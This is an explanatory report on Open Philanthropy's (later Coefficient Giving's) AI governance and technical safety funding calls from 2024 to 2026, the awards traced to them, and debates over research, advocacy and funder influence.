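Open Philanthropy had already tried a faster process in 2025, in its call for technical AI safety research. Applicants wrote a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, so the call was open to projects too small for the governance team. For small grants, a written plan and a short video call would probably be enough.

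The technical team was also more specific about what it wanted, listing 21 research areas, starring its favourites and warning that it would set a high bar for three others. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but for three more months the team accepted revised EOIs from people it had asked to resubmit, and occasionally late ones from others. A closing date let staff finish reading and move on to investigations, which was harder with a call meant to stay open indefinitely.

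Coefficient Giving changed its grant approval process for this call so that the team could move faster. In 2025 it gave $157 million to technical safety through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. Berger said the call had helped produce this increase, but he added that a slow start in 2024 made the growth look larger and that better AI models had made experimental safety research easier. By March 2026 other teams were considering a similar approval process, but the governance call had already closed.

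A faster process might not have worked as well for governance. A funder can judge many technical experiments from a short plan and a computing budget. An investigator judging a plan to influence legislation may also have to consider how opponents will react and whether the policy is good.

### Growth in 2026

In his March letter, Berger warned that the extra effort of creating organisations could mean that AI giving "doesn't actually increase dramatically in 2026". He hoped it would, but preferred long-term growth if he had to choose. Two months later, Muehlhauser estimated that Good Ventures would give about $1 billion, with more to come from other donors.

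By September the higher forecast looked right. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some commitments cover several years of work, so these figures do not show how much grantees will spend in 2026. Governance is not among the listed categories, so the figures also do not show how fast governance funding grew.

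Much of the increase came from larger grants and quicker decisions. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Under the governance call, an applicant could wait longer than that for a reply to the one-hour form. These changes partly support Alexander's view that more money could be granted with less investigation, but Coefficient Giving said staff time was still its main constraint.

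### What replaced the call?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a second general call for AI governance proposals. A July list of openings from Coefficient Giving included a new call on AI and global health, worth $10 million to $30 million, but none on governance.

The governance work continued under two teams. Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, joined in July 2026 to oversee US AI policy, among other work. Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser's team might still make some grants in US policy, but the plan was for Watney to take over all US policy work eventually.

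Watney's team also expected to look for projects itself. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised jobs on the team for grantmakers who would each direct tens of millions of dollars a year. It described grantmaking across the organisation as building new initiatives "rather than waiting for proposals to come in".

The closest substitute is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call launched in September 2026 for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. *About Project Tailwind* compares what Coefficient Giving wanted to the safety institutions of other industries, such as aviation's certification authorities and finance's independent auditors, so some governance projects could qualify. Coefficient Giving combined the public call with talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for people who refer successful founders.

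Tailwind is mainly for people starting something new, whereas Open Philanthropy's governance call had discouraged new organisations with broad aims and preferred researchers to work with established institutions. Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* said the funder did not expect to answer every submission and would automatically filter out those its systems flagged as AI-generated.

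The invented think tank could pitch its chip study to Tailwind as a new team at an existing organisation, an arrangement Coefficient Giving said it was willing to consider. It might also have applied to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. The initial form took under an hour, and Astralis expected to make final decisions within eight weeks. A study of how such countries could verify the location of chips might have qualified, but applications closed on 23 October 2026.

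## Which projects were funded?

At least four awards, totalling $1.57 million, came through the governance call: two research projects, a training programme and a workshop. When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it did not say which applications it had funded or how many, so readers have to search individual grant pages for the sentence that identifies them.

### How to recognise an award

A grant page usually opens with the recipient, amount and purpose, and closes with a few lines on any earlier support and the grant's focus area. For grants from the governance call, the closing lines also cite "a request for proposals for projects related to the responsible governance of AI", as in Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025). Pages for grants from the capacity-building call instead cite "a request for work that builds capacity to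 address risks from transformative AI".

A missing credit is harder to interpret. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*, which reproduces the funder's record of a February 2025 award, includes the credit. A listing of the same award by Open Philanthropy ends after describing the research, without the closing lines. The credit's absence from a shortened listing like this proves nothing. Its absence is stronger evidence when the other closing lines are present, although the funder could still have left it out.

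### The four awards

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Per year | Purpose | Closest subject area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $443,732 | Two years | $221,866 | Research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies, led by Matt Sheehan | International AI governance |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | $615,000 | Two years | $307,500 | Research on checking AI models without revealing their weights, led by Daniel Kang | Technical AI governance |
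| Speculative Technologies | $500,000 | Not stated | Unknown | A 15-week leadership programme in AI safety | No single area |
| International Conference on Machine Learning | $12,545 | Not stated | Unknown | A workshop on technical AI governance | Technical AI governance |

The grant pages do not assign awards to the call's six subject areas, so the last column is an inference from each project's purpose.

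Both research grants are near the bottom of the call's usual range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Carnegie, a Washington think tank, received 11% more than the minimum. However, that range was for first grants, and Carnegie was not a new grantee. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $597,717 over two years, or about $299,000 a year, for Sheehan's research on the same subject. The grant from the call was about a quarter smaller per year.

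The Illinois award also followed earlier support, from December 2024. In the call's FAQ, Open Philanthropy advised past grantees to contact their previous grant investigator directly, so the public form was not the obvious route for either recipient. These two institutions received two-thirds of the money in the four awards. The call let people apply without knowing the staff, so this is a modest result, though four awards are too few to show a pattern. The Illinois team may also have applied before its December grant, when it was still new to the funder.

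Good Ventures gives the length of the Speculative Technologies programme, 15 weeks, but not the length of the $500,000 grant. The money might also pay for months of preparation or for more than one group of participants, so it would be misleading to scale it up to a yearly figure of about $1.7 million. Good Ventures also does not say how many people took part. The grant would come to $25,000 per person for 20 participants and $10,000 for 50.

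The smallest award, $12,545, is about a sixteenth of the call's usual yearly minimum. It helped pay for a workshop in Vancouver that brought together machine learning researchers and policy experts, held with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025). It is not public whether other funders had turned the workshop down first. A grant this small makes sense only if it takes very little staff time. An investigator who grants $800,000 in two weeks of full-time work, as in the earlier invented example, would grant this amount in about an hour and a quarter.

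### Testing a model without seeing its weights

The Illinois project addresses a conflict between AI companies and outside evaluators. Evaluators want to be sure that the answers they receive come from the model they are testing, but companies do not want to hand over the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Applied to a model evaluation, it could work like this:

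1. The company publishes a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company cannot later swap in different weights that match it.
2. The evaluator sends a set of questions, such as 500 that test for dangerous knowledge of biology.
3. The company runs the model and returns the answers, along with a proof that a model with the original weights produced them.
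4. The evaluator checks the proof without ever seeing the weights.

This would stop a company from secretly substituting a safer model for the test. It would not show that the 500 questions were good ones. Nor would it show that customers get the same model, unless the company also supplied proofs for the version it sells. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest systems.

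Open Philanthropy also recommended a much larger grant for a different solution to the same problem. The OpenMined Foundation would receive $10,943,400 over two years to use secure enclaves and its own software, PySyft, in evaluations of frontier models, according to Good Ventures. An enclave is a trusted execution environment, like the one CNAS proposed for chips, where the evaluator's tests can run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. An enclave needs much less extra computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

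OpenMined's grant comes to about $5.5 million a year, nearly 18 times the Illinois award. Its description does not attribute the grant to the governance call. The two grants are compatible, since enclaves are closer to practical use with large models, and the research on proofs could eventually remove the need to trust a chipmaker.

### Governance grants that do not credit the call

OpenMined's grant was one of many governance grants in this period that fitted the call's subjects but are not credited to it. The closest match funds a University of Oxford programme in technical AI governance for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4,251,555, or about $5.42 million, over four years. That is roughly $1.36 million a year, well within the call's range, but Open Philanthropy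 usually preferred first grants of no more than two years. The record's closing lines do not credit the call, so the shared subject is not enough reason to count Oxford among its awards.

The largest of these grants supported an organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rather than a specific project. The institute, a think tank that works on standards, compute governance and international governance, received $11,510,081 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025). That is about $5.8 million a year, nearly three times the top of the call's usual range, and the total is more than seven times the four traced awards combined. The institute had already received support in April 2024, before the call opened.

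GovAI, the research centre that Open Philanthropy had supported since before the call, received several grants within eight months:

- In November 2024 it received $600,000 over three years and $400,000 over two, both for general support, according to Open Philanthropy. Each works out at $200,000 a year.
- In February 2025 it received $2,995,207 for general support and another $441,613 for building the field, according to Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants.
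- In June 2025 it received $2.8 million for research and for training people who want to enter the field, as recorded in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025).

Together these total about $7.2 million. The descriptions of the November and June grants include their closing lines and do not attribute the grants to the call for proposals.

Some smaller grants look much more like the call's awards. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for work led by Jakob Mökander at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, where his team planned to publish papers, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. The grant is almost the same size and length as the Illinois award. According to Open Philanthropy, the AI Standards Lab received $200,000 to develop standards and ways for companies to manage risk, and the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which encourages academic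 work on AI law, received $846,265 for its operating costs and activities. Open Philanthropy doesn't credit the call in its descriptions of these three grants, though all three have the closing lines where the credit would appear.

The call appears to have accounted for a small part of Open Philanthropy's governance giving. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, OpenMined, GovAI and Oxford alone received about $35 million, compared with $1.57 million for the four awards attributed to the call. The real gap is probably smaller, because these four are unlikely to be the call's only awards. The call was open from July 2024 to January 2026, but the three with known dates all fall between February and June 2025.

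### A project on chip smuggling

One grant may or may not have come through the call. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) announced a project on how smugglers and other buyers get around American controls on AI chips. The institute, a nonprofit, thanked Open Philanthropy but did not mention the call. Open Philanthropy lists the $240,597 grant in a table that has no room for a closing line that might name the call.

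IST set out to investigate why exporters and officials fail to enforce the controls, then design an enforcement programme involving several American agencies and foreign partners. This complements the work on secure chips described earlier, because a chip that reports its location is of little use unless an agency has the staff and legal authority to act on the report. The grant is within the call's range if it lasts one year, but if it lasts two, it comes to about $120,000 a year, well below the range.

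The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced its *AI Chip Export Control Initiative* in May 2025 and put four people on it, led by its chief executive, Philip Reiner. The project's page names the funder as Coefficient Giving, so IST must have edited it after Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025. The page still says IST "is launching" the project, so it is evidence that the project exists and has a team, but not that the enforcement plan is finished.

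### Two small awards for capacity building

Open Philanthropy also funded some very small projects through its capacity-building call. It recommended $22,450 for AI Safety Hungary, which runs seminars, gives individual career advice and supports fellowships organised by local groups. These activities are similar to those the call described.

Rutgers University received $26,675 for Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to write a paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance. This was a less obvious choice because the paper was direct research on a subject the governance call covered, but the grant was far below the governance team's usual minimum. Staff evidently did not apply the boundary between the programmes rigidly.

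Open Philanthropy also funded governance work through its capacity-building programme without crediting either call. ERA, which runs research fellowships, received about $2.34 million for two fellowship programmes on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under capacity building, so a search limited to its AI focus area would miss it.

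### What the grants database leaves out

A complete search of the grants database would still miss some awards. In his review of 2024, Berger explained that the database generally excludes grants Open Philanthropy advised on but other donors paid for. He did not want to take undue credit for those donors' work or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. He acknowledged that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work, and said it might be withdrawn because it almost entirely duplicated Good Ventures' own. Searching both databases would therefore find few of the missing grants.

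The omission matters for this call because other donors could fund its applicants. If an investigator liked an applicant's proposal to study liability law and one of those donors paid for it, the call would have worked as intended, but the grant would probably not appear in the database.

Nobody can estimate the number of missing awards from the published totals. The 15% share from other donors in 2024 covers every cause, and Open Philanthropy launched a fund against lead poisoning that year that raised $104 million, partly from Good Ventures. The share for AI governance could be much higher or lower.

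### Research, advocacy and influence

The grants are relevant to two possible objections to Open Philanthropy's AI governance funding. One is that too much of it goes to research and too little to advocacy. The other is that it gives one funder too much influence over policy.

The call's four known awards fit the complaint about research. None of them funds a group to campaign for a law, and the call was mainly for work to develop and vet ideas. Funding such work is a poor use of money if good proposals already exist and fail because their opponents are better organised. The political setbacks Berger described in 2024 give that view some support.

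Open Philanthropy funded advocacy outside the call. Global Shield received two grants totalling $2.32 million over two years to press for policies against global catastrophic risks, at first in the United States and Australia, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ancestors Policy received $580,236 for similar work. The two groups' combined funding was nearly twice the total of the call's four known awards, although Global Shield's money also covers biosecurity. The Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "AI-related issue promotion" as well as policy research and education, received $3 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy.

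The complaint is therefore stronger against the call than against the funder as a whole, where it is about how much money each kind of work received. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy alone received about four times as much as Global Shield and Good Ancestors combined. One defence of that balance is Muehlhauser's old worry that grants could backfire, since a successful campaign for a bad law does more damage than a mistaken paper. But this defence is weaker once the funder is confident that a policy would help, because getting the policy adopted then adds more than further research.

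The worry about influence applies mostly to Open Philanthropy's giving in general. An official might read a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, attend a Tony Blair Institute roundtable and consult a researcher at Oxford. If all three agreed, the official might take this as independent confirmation without knowing that they shared a funder. Open Philanthropy also supported a European technology policy fellowship run by Training for Good, which adds training as another channel of influence.

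Open Philanthropy can respond that its call invited disagreement, even about policies it favoured. It also publishes many of its grants, and IST named it in the title of its announcement. Disclosure helps officials trace the money, except where another donor paid and the database omits the grant. But it doesn't show whether grantees soften their conclusions in the hope of a renewal. A record of how often grantees publicly opposed policies Open Philanthropy favoured, and whether they received more money afterwards, would be better evidence.
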